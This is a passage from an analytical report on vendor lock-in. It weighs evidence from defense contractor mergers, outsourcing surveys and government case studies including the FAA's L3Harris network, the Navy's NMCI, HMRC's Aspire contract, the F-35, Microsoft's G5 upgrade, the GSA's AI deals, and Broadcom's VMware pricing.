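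The most direct evidence on cost comes from 194 major weapons programmes, whose costs the Department of Defense must report to Congress. Carril and Duggan compared 118 programmes run by companies that merged with 76 run by companies that did not. After a merger, a programme's total cost was 1 to 2 percent higher, and its annual cost growth, adjusted for changes in quantity, was about 2 percentage points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison would miss a general rise in prices if the mergers also let the other companies charge more, although costs did not rise much in either group.

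Carril and Duggan favor the explanation that contractors depend too much on the government to exploit it. The government provides about 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue and will award many more contracts in future. But the mergers may also have made the companies more efficient, and the researchers could not determine which explanation is right. They also could not observe quality, and a contractor with fewer rivals might keep its price steady but do less field testing.

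Whatever the reason, having fewer rival contractors to choose from changed how the government bought, and probably who bore the risk of overruns, without a detectable change in cost. Looking only at prices would have missed these effects of the mergers. A small company that buys software alongside thousands of others has much less power over its supplier than the government does, so the reassuring result on cost may not apply to it. The study also measures the effects of losing rival contractors, not what it would cost the government to move work from one contractor to another.

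### Surveys of outsourced IT

In *The application development outsourcing contract decision*, Whitten (2004) surveyed IT managers whose organisations had paid outside companies to develop software. He asked whether they were satisfied and how hard it was to leave, and compared organisations that had stayed with the same company, switched to another, or brought the work back in-house (known as backsourcing).

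Whitten's questionnaire contained 39 statements about switching costs, covering the search for new staff, the time and money already invested in the old relationship, the privileges a departing customer would lose, and the need to set up a new management system. Other questions dealt with the supplier's service, the customer's satisfaction and the quality of the relationship. By including all of these in one statistical model, Whitten could in principle tell whether switching costs were related to the decision among equally satisfied customers.

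Customers were more likely to have ended a contract if the supplier had communicated poorly, been slow or unreliable, or left users with a weak understanding of their systems. Unexpectedly, high switching costs of four kinds were also associated with ending the contract.

Customers who left may have reported higher switching costs because they had already been through the move, which is a likelier explanation than high costs causing them to leave. Managers who had brought work back in-house were asked whether they agreed that "locating new IT employees took a great deal of time". They were describing something that had already happened, while managers who had stayed could only guess what a move would involve. If people tend to underestimate the trouble beforehand, those who left will report higher costs even if the true costs were the same for everyone. Managers who left may also have exaggerated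 the difficulty of the move, or the old supplier's faults, to justify their decision.

The sample is a further weakness. Whitten wrote to 6,000 executives and received 160 completed questionnaires, a response rate of less than 3%. Many of the others had no recent experience of outsourcing, so the true refusal rate was lower than these figures suggest, but nobody knows how well the 160 represent the rest. He also chose which questionnaire to send to people with several kinds of experience, trying to balance those who stayed and those who left, so the proportions in his sample don't show how often customers leave. According to earlier research he cites, customers discontinue about a third of outsourcing contracts, sometimes only to renegotiate with the same supplier.

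Whitten and Wakefield (2006) drew on theories of transaction costs and social exchange in *Measuring switching costs in IT outsourcing services*. A later survey, *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* (2010), produced results closer to what the theory of lock-in predicts. Customers facing high switching costs preferred to continue with their supplier and were least inclined to bring the work back in-house. Their preference for switching vendors depended on the type of switching cost.

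That ordering makes sense if a customer that has outsourced its programming no longer employs enough programmers, because another vendor can supply a team, whereas a customer that takes the work back has to recruit one. But the survey compared average costs among customers that had made different choices, so it cannot establish that the costs caused the choices. Comparing it with Whitten's earlier result also shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked and when.

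Accounting records avoid some of these problems because they show what customers did over many years and do not rely on anyone's memory. Researchers followed the IT outsourcing choices of 1,318 American credit unions, which are banks owned by their members, for 11 years. They estimated that switching would cost a credit union about a third of its average annual spending on professional services. The estimated cost was about 50 percent lower for credit unions that switched than for those that stayed, as one would expect if high costs keep customers in place.

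The researchers also tried to separate the credit unions that stayed deliberately from those that stayed for other reasons. They took the difference in switching costs between the two groups as a measure of lock-in, and their most conservative estimate was about 70 percent of a year's spending on professional services. Most of the switching cost came from the particular relationship and credit union, and much less from conditions in the wider market. However, these costs are inferred from a model of the credit unions' choices and are not recorded expenses. If some stayed because they liked their vendor in ways the accounts do not record, the model may count part of that satisfaction as a switching cost.

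## Case reports: government networks, outsourced IT and weapons support

The credit unions' switching costs were estimated with a statistical model. Auditors can read contracts and invoices and question officials, so they can report what a particular buyer handed over, what it later paid and why it stayed with the vendor.

Audits of government contracts overrepresent failures, because legislators ask for them after an outage or a cost overrun, and hardly anyone asks for one when a department has changed supplier without trouble. Even accurate audits therefore can't be used to estimate how often buyers become trapped. They are better evidence of how a buyer loses its alternatives. A few also allow a useful comparison, for instance between two contracts that the same agency gave to the same company.

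### An air traffic network that its user does not own

In July 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, hired the Harris Corporation to replace seven communications networks with one. The new network carries controllers' conversations with pilots, radar data, flight plans and weather reports. Harris, which became L3Harris in a 2019 merger, built and runs the network. In *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure Program* (2006), the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, describes the contract as essentially a 15-year lease.

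In 2004 the FAA expected to save $820 million by 2017 by moving off its old networks. The move was slow, and by the end of fiscal year 2005 the FAA had disconnected only 591 of 19,322 old circuits. Because it was paying for old and new networks at once, it spent $217 million on the old ones that year instead of the planned $181 million. The move was also risky. In October 2005 the FAA ordered the wrong number of circuits for a site serving Chicago's O'Hare airport, and controllers lost radar data. They had to reduce traffic for more than seven hours, until the FAA switched back to Verizon's network, the largest of the old ones. Completing the move would remove that fallback.

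Four years later a Harris engineer replaced a router and copied a faulty configuration onto the new one. About three quarters of the routes on the new fibre network were blocked for five hours, and 820 flights ran late. An automatic alarm had failed because it was misconfigured. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2010) found that the FAA had been unaware of the configuration error, although it had three representatives at Harris's site. FAA officials acknowledged that they needed their own means of monitoring the network, but the tool they were developing would not let them watch it directly. The inspector general advised the FAA to put trained and experienced staff on the team overseeing Harris.

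At that time the FAA could still send new work elsewhere. The office in charge of a new aircraft-tracking system decided not to use Harris's network because of concerns about its reliability and security. That office had no existing service to move, while the FAA already had more than 20,000 services running through Harris.

On 13 November 2026 an L3Harris technician went to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, to install a router as part of a change from copper lines to fibre. He had tried and failed in October. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a fault on the main fibre line interfered with the router's configuration and that the technician went ahead anyway. The resulting traffic overwhelmed parts of the network. Radio and radar connections became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route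 control centres, according to MeriTalk, and the FAA stopped nearly all departures nationwide for almost five hours. Controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft that were in the air at the time. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

Two days later the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said on television that he wanted to replace L3Harris. Biometric Update's *DHS faces widening vendor lock-in risks across biometric and identity systems* quotes him as saying, "I can't cancel the network that they own, and I operate on." On 2 December he told a Senate subcommittee that the company had refused to hand over its records of the outage. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

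L3Harris disputes this, telling the Associated Press that it had given the FAA full access and that officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters the day after the outage. Both accounts could be true if the officials could read the logs there but did not get copies. When a senator asked whether the contract obliged the company to provide the logs, Duffy replied that he had not seen the exact language, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*, which relays a report by the news site Mediaite. If the contract does not mention logs, the dispute illustrates Grossman and Hart's point that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open.

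The companies also disagree about the cause. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change to fibre. Cisco, which made one of the routers, concluded in a report seen by The Wall Street Journal (*Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*) that L3Harris had put routers with a broadcasting feature in the wrong parts of the network and had been slow to notice the instability. The maker of the other type said its device had worked as configured. L3Harris points out that it has moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre, largely without interrupting service.

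These findings were still preliminary in early December. Duffy had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the company's work and the FAA's oversight of it. He admitted that the oversight should have been far better. He was also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, so he had a reason to stress how badly the FAA needed to replace its old network.

It is harder to say what L3Harris gained from its position, because the FAA's spending totals do not separate the company's profit from its costs. The FAA was spending about $146 million a year on the network in 2010. The agency says it has paid L3Harris more than $7 billion since 2002 and that the company billed it $950 million in fiscal 2026. Meanwhile, the number of services on the network has grown only from about 25,000 to 30,000. This looks like a supplier raising its price to a customer that cannot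 leave, though the recent bills may include the conversion to fibre and other work that the FAA did not buy in 2010, and telephone companies have raised their charges for old copper connections.

The FAA has been trying for years to replace the network L3Harris provides. Five large companies competed for the new network, and in March 2023 Verizon won a 15-year contract worth $2.4 billion, "unseating" L3Harris, as Bruno puts it in *Verizon Bests L3Harris To Win Next FAA Networking Backbone Contract*. In August 2026, with the old network still in use, the FAA put AT&T in charge of the replacement without a new competition and kept Verizon in a smaller role. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Awards AT&T $74M to Kick Off Network Overhaul*, the FAA said a competition would have taken at least 22 months and made its December 2028 deadline impossible to meet. The FAA also said AT&T was the only provider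 of its size willing and able to commit the resources. By skipping a competition so that it could leave L3Harris sooner, the FAA gave up some of its bargaining power with AT&T.

The FAA's difficulty is therefore in moving thousands of connections while controllers are using them, not in finding companies that want the work. Duffy himself said that changing contractors could add risk.

The FAA terminated another contract with Harris, for a new system to carry controllers' voice communications, before the system had got past a demonstration. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA delayed for some time after its own staff had raised concerns, because letting Harris continue cost it little. Air traffic did not yet depend on this system, as it did on the work for which the FAA kept Harris, but two contracts are too few to prove that dependence made the difference. The delay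 also shows that an agency can be slow to dismiss a supplier even when it isn't locked in.

The case is mixed evidence for step 4 of the argument about AI, in which users tolerate warning signs or grant more latitude. The FAA kept its supplier after a serious failure in 2009 and was still using it when a similar failure occurred 17 years later. But Duffy responded to the second failure by proposing closer monitoring, so the FAA's dependence has not led it to give L3Harris more latitude.

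### How the Navy bought back its own network

The US Navy outsourced most of its onshore office computing. In 2000 it hired Electronic Data Systems (EDS) to supply and run computers, email and networks for about 700,000 users under a five-year contract worth an estimated $6.9 billion, according to Federal News Network's *Navy renews NMCI contract* (2010). The Navy oversaw the contract by measuring EDS's performance, an approach that Defense One's *As NMCI ends, Navy shifts net strategy* (2009) calls hands-off.

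The Navy later extended the contract by three years, to September 2010, at a cost of $3 billion. eWeek reported at the time that the Navy did not consider competing bids. The Navy planned a replacement contract that would give it more control, but this was not ready when the extension ran out. By then Hewlett-Packard (HP) had bought EDS, and in July 2010 the Navy signed a "continuity of services" contract with HP, again without competition. Taylor's *Navy Delays Starting the NGEN* puts the price of that contract at $3.4 billion for another 43 months. Shachtman's *HP Holds Navy Network “Hostage” for $3.3 Billion* (2010) describes sailors with tiny inboxes and local networks that went down for days during a software upgrade.

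Some of that $3.4 billion paid for three and a half years of service, and some went toward making it possible to change contractors. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the contract also transferred the network's equipment and intellectual property to the Navy. Inside Defense's *NGEN Alternatives* reported that by October 2010 the Navy had acquired copyrights from HP and planned to buy equipment as it needed it. A rival could hardly have bid to run the network without knowing how it worked or being able to use its equipment. The Navy could have asked every bidder to include these rights in its offer ten years earlier, but by 2010 it had to buy them from the only company that held them.

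The plan for greater control was expensive. *Is the NMCI Replacement Too Risky?* (Strassmann, 2011) notes that GAO reported in 2011 that the first stage of the replacement would cost about $15.6 billion, $4.7 billion more than other options. The plan involved 21 contractual relationships. GAO's *Next Generation Enterprise Network* found that by 2012 the main steps towards the new contracts were running between 6 and 17 months late.

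The Navy finally held its competition in 2013, and HP won. Two competitors protested, including a part of Harris, which ran the FAA's network. GAO found no merit in Harris's objections, according to Federal News Network. The new contract was worth up to $3.45 billion over five years, according to The Business Journals. That is at most about $690 million a year, compared with about $950 million a year under the continuity contract.

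The comparison is rough, because the earlier sum included equipment and the Navy did more of the work itself under the later contract. Still, it fits the theory that a buyer can get better terms from an incumbent by improving its alternatives, without leaving. In 2020 the Navy switched suppliers, awarding the main contract to Leidos. The business that EDS had set up to serve the Navy had held the work for two decades. It had left HP in 2017 and by 2020 belonged to Perspecta. Changing suppliers became practical only after the Navy had bought the network.

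### Britain's tax computers

In 1994 the Inland Revenue, then the British tax authority, outsourced its computing to EDS, the company that later ran the Navy's network. When the contract ended in 2004, the Inland Revenue held a competition and moved the work to Capgemini, with Fujitsu as the main subcontractor. Many EDS staff transferred to Capgemini and took their knowledge of the tax systems with them. The change shows that a very large customer can replace its supplier if the people who understand the systems can move too.

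The new contract, Aspire, covered most of the technology of what soon became HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments for Parliament, examined it in *Managing and Replacing the Aspire Contract* (2014). HMRC had spent £7.9 billion through Aspire by March 2014, and the main suppliers had made a combined profit of £1.2 billion, about 16 percent of that. HMRC had first expected the contract to cost around £4 billion, but it was on course to cost more than £10 billion by 2017.

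Part of the increase paid for additional work. The Inland Revenue had merged with the customs department in 2005 and brought that department's systems into the contract, and HMRC had also extended Aspire by three years. The 16 percent profit does not prove exploitation either, because we don't know what another supplier would have charged. Stronger evidence is that HMRC weakened its later position when it renegotiated the contract. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it for trading some of its commercial protections for short-term savings.

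Aspire did keep the tax systems running reliably. This made leaving risky, because a failed changeover could have interrupted the collection of most of the government's revenue. HMRC had planned to replace the whole contract in 2017 with many smaller ones, but in 2014 the auditors found that it had made little progress and lacked some of the skills it would need. HMRC then moved more slowly, taking over services in stages. It set up its own company to employ technical staff, including some from its suppliers, and kept part of the work with Capgemini until 2020.

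The staged exit lowered the risk of each step, but the incumbent stayed three years past the planned end. Capgemini continued to work for HMRC afterwards, but HMRC now employed more people who understood its systems and could divide the work among several suppliers.

### Maintaining the F-35 without the data

HMRC could recover technical knowledge by hiring people who had it. The US military has found this harder with Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter aircraft, because companies own some of the information the military lacks.

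When the programme began in 2001, the Department of Defense expected the contractor to look after the aircraft throughout its life, and it did not obtain all the drawings, repair instructions and other technical data it would need to do this work itself. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that this approach had created a perpetual monopoly and that the Air Force would not repeat the mistake with its next fighter.

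GAO examined the effects the same year in *DOD and the Military Services Need to Reassess the Future Sustainment Strategy* (2023). In March 2023 the F-35 fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55 percent of the time, far below the military's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. Mechanics told GAO that without detailed technical data they could not make some repairs on base that they thought were within their ability. They had to send the part away and wait, or rely on the manufacturer's representatives.

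The lack of data therefore lets a supplier charge a high price for repairs and also prevents the military's own mechanics from learning how the parts work, so the contractor's lead in knowledge grows with each repair. This switching cost differs from the credit unions', which a customer could settle with a single payment.

GAO listed missing data as one of several problems. The military was also short of spare parts, training and support equipment, and it was years behind in setting up its own repair workshops. The rate of working aircraft might have been low even with all the drawings, so the 55 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of lock-in.

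Congress has required the military services to take over management of F-35 maintenance by October 2027. GAO found that the Department of Defense had not yet decided which work it wanted to do itself or which technical data it needed to do that work. Some of the data belongs to Lockheed's subcontractors, so the department would have to negotiate with more than one company. The department's bargaining power was greatest before it chose the design, because no competitor can supply the drawings of an aircraft that already exists.

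### Two makers of fighter engines

The engines of earlier American fighters are a test of the obvious remedy, a second supplier. In the 1970s the US Air Force bought the engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters from one company, Pratt & Whitney. The engine, the F100, tended to stall and wore out faster than expected, and Air Force officials thought the company was in no hurry to fix these problems at its own expense.

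In 1979 the Air Force began paying General Electric to adapt an engine for the B-1 bomber as an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's fighter engine. In 1984 it split the next year's order, buying 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. It kept dividing its purchases in later years and had the F-16 redesigned so that new aircraft could take either engine. Without that redesign, General Electric's engine would have been a much weaker threat to Pratt & Whitney, because the Air Force could not have used it in the F-16.

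Faced with a competitor, Pratt & Whitney offered a more durable version of its engine and better warranties before it had lost any orders. In testimony to Congress in 2007, GAO cited estimates that the competition had saved about 30 percent of the cost of buying engines over its first four years, and about 21 percent once operation and maintenance were included.

Those percentages depend on a guess about what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a competitor. The Air Force also had to pay to develop a second engine, stock parts for both, and train mechanics on both. Each manufacturer made fewer engines than a sole supplier would have. A second source is easier to justify when buying thousands of engines than when buying a few. The improvement in the engine is easier to see than the saving, and it is more relevant to the argument about AI, which is about a supplier's conduct more than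 its price.

The Pentagon also planned two competing engines for the F-35 as insurance, but later came to see the second as wasteful and cancelled it in 2011 to save money, over the objections of supporters in Congress. All F-35s now use a Pratt & Whitney engine.

### Suppliers that raise prices or threaten to leave

Federal agencies that were slow to give up old telephone and data lines faced a sudden price increase as they ran out of time, one of the few such cases on record. GAO's *GSA Should Assess Agencies’ Effectiveness at Preventing Service Disruptions* (2026) covers six departments' move to a new telecommunications contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys such services for the whole government, had told agencies to finish by September 2022. The six took more than three years longer, and GSA had to extend the old contracts for them. The agreements agencies signed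 for the last extension did not stop vendors from raising prices or withdrawing services.

The Department of Homeland Security paid $5.9 million for services under the largest of the old contracts in February 2025 and $16.9 million in March, an increase of 188 percent. The six departments' combined bills rose by 206 percent, from $13.4 million to $40.9 million.

At least part of the increase came from rising costs rather than the vendors' bargaining power. Telephone companies were phasing out the older technology, which usually runs over copper lines, and a shrinking network costs more per customer to maintain. GSA officials attributed the increase to rising costs of this kind. Federal regulators had also stopped requiring some of the companies to offer the older technology at regulated rates. The figures still show how exposed the agencies were, since they had to pay whatever the vendors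 charged or lose the lines.

Some agencies were unhappy with their new vendors too. Officials at Homeland Security's headquarters told GAO that agencies were unlikely to dismiss a vendor for poor work, because the next one would probably be no better. Three companies had most of the orders, and all had fallen short. This problem differs from a high switching cost, because the customer would gain nothing by leaving even if the move were free.

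GAO chose these six departments because they had a lot left to do in September 2024, so the average agency among the 221 whose transition GSA was managing probably fared better. GSA later announced that the remaining old lines would stop working by May 2026 whether or not an agency had a replacement, and all six departments reported that they had finished or would finish by then. The firm deadline may have worked where several flexible ones had not, but GSA did not know whether any agency had lost service as a result.

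A supplier can also threaten to stop work. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX, his rocket company, would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative, Starliner, had returned from its first crewed test without its crew because of faulty thrusters, which left NASA with only the Russian Soyuz as an alternative to Dragon. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

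NASA had tried to avoid depending on one supplier by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts. Boeing was still under contract in 2025 but could not do the work, so NASA had little bargaining power with SpaceX.

SpaceX also depended on the government, which paid it billions of dollars. Emerson's account of power as mutual dependence would predict that neither side would carry out its threat, and neither did. But Musk made his threat in anger, and it could have cost SpaceX a lot of money. The pricing formulas from economics are based on a supplier that calculates its profit, so they would have been a poor guide to what Musk might say. He withdrew the threat so quickly that nobody can tell what the government would have conceded to keep Dragon flying.

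### How buyers lose the ability to judge a supplier

In several of these cases, the buyer had trouble seeing what its supplier was doing. *From Customer to Hostage*, an essay in the newsletter Can We Still Govern?, treats this as the root of the problem. It argues that the American government buys technology as if it were pencils or office furniture and considers its own role in the work unimportant.

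The loss happens gradually. An agency hands over a system, and the people who ran it join the contractor, retire or move to other work. The officials who remain manage the contract. They can check whether the supplier met its targets, but they no longer do the work they would need to do to know whether the targets are sensible. According to the essay, large business systems make this worse because an agency has to change how it works to suit them and needs teams of consultants to connect them to everything else. Managing the software, data and contracts then becomes so complicated that the agency hires more contractors to help.

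The essay's main example is a logistics system that the US Air Force commissioned in 2004 from Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation. The Air Force cancelled it eight years later, after spending a billion dollars. A Senate report criticised the Air Force for failing to follow methods that worked in the private sector. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, concluded instead that the people responsible "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying", and that possibly nobody in the world had known how long the system would take or what it would cost.

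That last remark weakens the example. If nobody could have estimated the cost, more experts on the Air Force's staff might not have saved the project, though they might have advised against starting it. The Air Force was also able to cancel the system, so this was a failed purchase rather than a case of lock-in.

As an example of successful buyers, the essay cites a 2007 study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced technology. This is consistent with the idea that keeping expertise makes a customer more successful, but well-run banks may simply find it easier to attract good technical staff. The essay concludes that the government needs many more technologists, along with purchasing officers, lawyers and data-rights specialists who understand software, and that it should run some systems itself.

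The FAA's experience fits the essay's account fairly well. In 2010 its inspector general told it to build its own expertise, and in 2026 the transport secretary admitted that oversight had again been inadequate. But the FAA had not lost all its knowledge. The Wall Street Journal reported that, hours into the November outage, an FAA employee helped trace the problem to the site in Arkansas.

Duffy now wants to bring in an outside company to help monitor L3Harris, and has named AT&T, Lumen and Verizon as candidates. They have the technical skill, but AT&T and Verizon are also building the replacement network, so either might have its own reasons to find fault with L3Harris. The FAA would still need staff who could tell whether the criticism was fair.

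## Case reports: dominant software vendors

A vendor that sells one product to thousands of customers loses little when one leaves, and it can change its prices or licence terms for everyone at once. But popular products attract rivals, so a software customer, unlike the owner of an F-35, usually has several alternatives, though the cost of switching makes it hard to move to one of them.

### Microsoft's free security upgrade

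In late 2020 American authorities discovered that Russian hackers had stolen data from several federal agencies, including the one responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees used a Microsoft licence known as the G3, which lacked security tools that might have alerted the agencies to the intrusion. Microsoft included those tools only in the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. Some members of Congress accused the company of charging extra for basic security.

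In August 2021, at the administration's request, Microsoft offered agencies the G5's security tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. Eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer described it to the news organisation ProPublica as a way to sell an upgrade that agencies had resisted for years, partly because the agencies already had other vendors' products for some of the same tasks. An earlier free trial of a single auditing tool had attracted fewer users than Microsoft wanted. This time, its consultants worked inside the agencies and also trained the staff.

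Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to save money by cancelling rival security products, since the G5 made them redundant. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman who now works for a competitor, said one upgrade could replace the products of half a dozen vendors. An agency that took this advice during the free year made it harder to switch back, because it would have had to buy the old products again, install them and retrain its staff.

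When vendors compete for the first contract, a low initial price can offset the higher price that follows. Microsoft avoided that competition by adding the upgrade to contracts it already held, at a 100 percent discount. Rivals had no chance to offer two free years instead of one. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told ProPublica that the free services let the government skip one competition and locked it in for later ones. The Federal Trade Commission has since begun investigating Microsoft, and ProPublica reported that a key area of interest is how the company bundles its office, security and cloud products.

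Former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. The extra 60 percent is based on retail prices, and customers this large may have negotiated discounts, so the government's bill could have risen by less.

Microsoft says its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the administration. It says agencies were free to use other vendors and kept the upgrade because it performed well. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, said officials had no special preference for Microsoft but "knew it worked". The department says it had tested several vendors' products.

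The renewals fit either explanation. The salespeople's accounts are good evidence that Microsoft expected the trial to lock customers in, since a vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would pay. They are weaker evidence of why customers paid. The attack had also made agencies more willing to spend on security. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, called it a wake-up call for customers who had wrongly thought they had enough protection.

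The case also bears on step 4 of the argument about AI, that dependent users tolerate warning signs. After a breach involving a flaw in Microsoft's software, the government gave Microsoft a larger role in its security. In 2023 Chinese hackers used other Microsoft lapses to read senior officials' email, and a federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. The following year, two senators complained that the Defense Department was still increasing its dependence on Microsoft. This fits step 4 better than the FAA's experience with L3Harris does. But the agencies needed better security tools in 2021, and Microsoft's came with software they already used. They might have chosen those tools for convenience alone, without fearing the cost of leaving.

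### AI tools for a dollar or less

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced that federal agencies could get a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1. It offered Google's Gemini for 47 cents and later xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compared these deals with Microsoft's free year and advised agencies to consider how their costs might grow.

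*GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) explains that GSA wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and at negligible cost. GSA also launched USAi, a free service where agencies could experiment with AI. By May 2026, about 3.4 million government users had access to AI through these and similar deals, but that figure does not show how many used it or depended on it. GSA warns that usage costs "can grow quickly" and tells agencies to set limits.

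The main critic was Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force whose company, Ask Sage, sells AI services to the government and so had business to lose. He objected that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage filed protests with GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, alleging that they would cause lock-in, undermine competition and breach security requirements. It later filed a third protest, against the Google deal.

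GAO dismissed the first two protests in December 2025 without deciding whether the deals would cause lock-in. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), its decision on the OpenAI deal, GAO explained that GSA had made the deal by changing the price list in an existing contract with a reseller, Carahsoft, and that it does not normally review changes to awarded contracts. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, but only a company that could have bid for the contract may raise that objection. Ask Sage sells its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier to the contract holder rather than a potential bidder. GAO dismissed the protest about Anthropic in a matching decision. Chaillan said that the government was using "exploitative loopholes", Washington Technology reported.

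The procurement lawyer Michael Garland points out that the deals cover the vendor's own chat page but generally leave out API access, which lets other software use the model. Employees therefore have to work in the vendor's product, whereas an agency with API access could write a program that sends each request to whichever company's model suits it best.

But the omission may also limit lock-in. An agency cannot build its other systems around a model that it cannot connect to them, and an employee who drafts letters on one company's chat page can easily try another's.

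Garland worries more about what agencies will build once they use AI seriously, such as models with extra training for the agency's work, search indexes, and AI agents for particular tasks. He argues that an agency may own all its data and still be unable to move these tools to another vendor, so switching would mean losing everything the system had been built to do.

An engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches worked out what one such move would cost. In April 2026 OpenAI mistakenly told customers that it would withdraw a model his clients used to search documents. The model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the search compares the lists. A different model's numbers would not be comparable, so he would have had to convert millions of documents again and test the results. He estimated that this would take weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars across dozens of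 clients. This switching cost is real but limited, because he had kept the original documents and the code that converts them. A customer that does the same would avoid the total loss that Garland fears.

The AI deals also differ from Microsoft's offer in that several companies made them at about the same time. An agency could take two or three for a few dollars and keep a second supplier for a year. A price near zero is consistent with the theory that suppliers compete for later profits, but also with companies only wanting publicity and users. The test of Chaillan's charge is what agencies pay after the first year and whether they can leave if they dislike the price.

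### What Broadcom did with VMware's customers

VMware makes virtualisation software, which divides one physical server into many virtual ones. When the chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023, many customers already relied on its products to run their computing. Broadcom had never given these customers a discount to win them. Their earlier bargain with VMware protected them only as far as they and VMware had foreseen what a later owner might do.

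Under the old terms, a customer could pay once for a perpetual licence to use the software indefinitely and buy support separately. Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licences and monthly pay-as-you-go plans. It replaced them with subscriptions to product bundles, with a three-year minimum commitment, according to a report covered in Computing's *European customers rail against Broadcom's 1,500% VMware price hike*. Customers with perpetual licences could keep running the software but still needed Broadcom for support and updates. The right to use a product therefore protects a customer much less than the right and ability to maintain it.

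The telecommunications company AT&T sued Broadcom in 2024, arguing that its contract gave it the right to renew support. AT&T said its bill would rise by 1,050 percent, to more than 11 times the old price. The two companies later entered settlement talks. European cloud companies reported price increases of 800 to 1,500 percent.

These figures probably overstate the typical rise. The European ones come from a body set up by CISPE, a trade association of cloud companies, including Amazon's cloud business, that was campaigning against Broadcom. Most of these companies rent out computing built on VMware's software, so they bought it on different terms from ordinary businesses. CISPE also cited increases of up to 12 times, but the research firm Gartner said two to three times the old price was more common, as Fierce Network's *Broadcom’s VMware overhaul draws ire from European cloud group* reports.

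Broadcom has defended subscriptions as the software industry standard and says that VMware had begun moving to them before the takeover. It also says it halved the list price of its main bundle, VMware Cloud Foundation. Both sides' accounts of the pricing could be true, because a customer that wanted the whole bundle might have paid less than before, while one that needed only the basic product had to pay for the rest as well.

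Customers and their associations have complained to several authorities. The German association of IT users, Voice, complained in May 2025 about price rises of several hundred percent and pressure on customers whose contracts were expiring, according to heise online's *European cloud providers*. CISPE asked a court to annul the European Union's approval of Broadcom's takeover of VMware, and the EU has defended its approval. In January 2026 Broadcom signalled that it would end the programme through which most European cloud companies sold VMware products. CISPE then filed a competition complaint and asked the European Commission for emergency measures while it investigates.

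BornCity's *CISPE says* reports that all but one of CISPE's members accepted the new terms despite their complaints, because they had very little notice before their old licences ran out. Most members also changed their software and hardware so that they would need fewer VMware licences.

An expensive contract is some evidence of how much the customer expected a move to cost. Suppose a company that used to pay 100 a year signs a three-year contract at 300 a year, which adds 600 to its fees over the term. If a rival would have supplied an equally good product for 100 a year, the company must have expected the move to cost at least 600, or six years of its old fees. But some customers had no time to move before the renewal date, so their contracts reflect how much they expected a gap in service to cost.

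Customers who cannot leave at once may leave later. Ars Technica's *"Negative" views of Broadcom driving thousands of VMware migrations, rival says* (2026) reports that the head of Nutanix, one of VMware's biggest competitors, claimed in April 2026 that about 30,000 customers had moved to his company. He had an obvious interest in giving a high number. ITPro's *Is a VMware exodus looming?* reports that 86 percent of companies are reducing their dependence on VMware, a figure that includes companies that still use it for most of their work.

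Because customers leave slowly, lock-in looks stronger in the first year after a price rise than it does after five. The rise can still be profitable for the software's owner, who collects the higher price until each customer has finished moving. *VMware Explore 2025*, by the technology analyst firm Forrester, describes customers' choice as one between steep price rises and arduous migrations. It also raises the question of whether staff who have built their careers on VMware would stay with an employer that gave it up.

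### One Palantir system replaced and another extended

In March 2022 the British government launched Homes for Ukraine, under which households take in refugees. Palantir, an American data-software company, offered to run the scheme's data system for free. It had the system working in nine days, according to Tech Trenches, and six months later the free period ended and a paid contract began.

The National Audit Office found that Palantir had won two contracts totalling £10 million without competition. Tech Monitor reported that the government's chief commercial officer wrote to the company to express concern about it offering free services to gain a commercial advantage. The ministry in charge had planned to find another supplier when the contract expired in 2023, and calculated that this could be better value. After investigating further, it kept Palantir, according to UKAuthority's *DLUHC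 retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme*. Up to this point, the case closely resembles Microsoft's.

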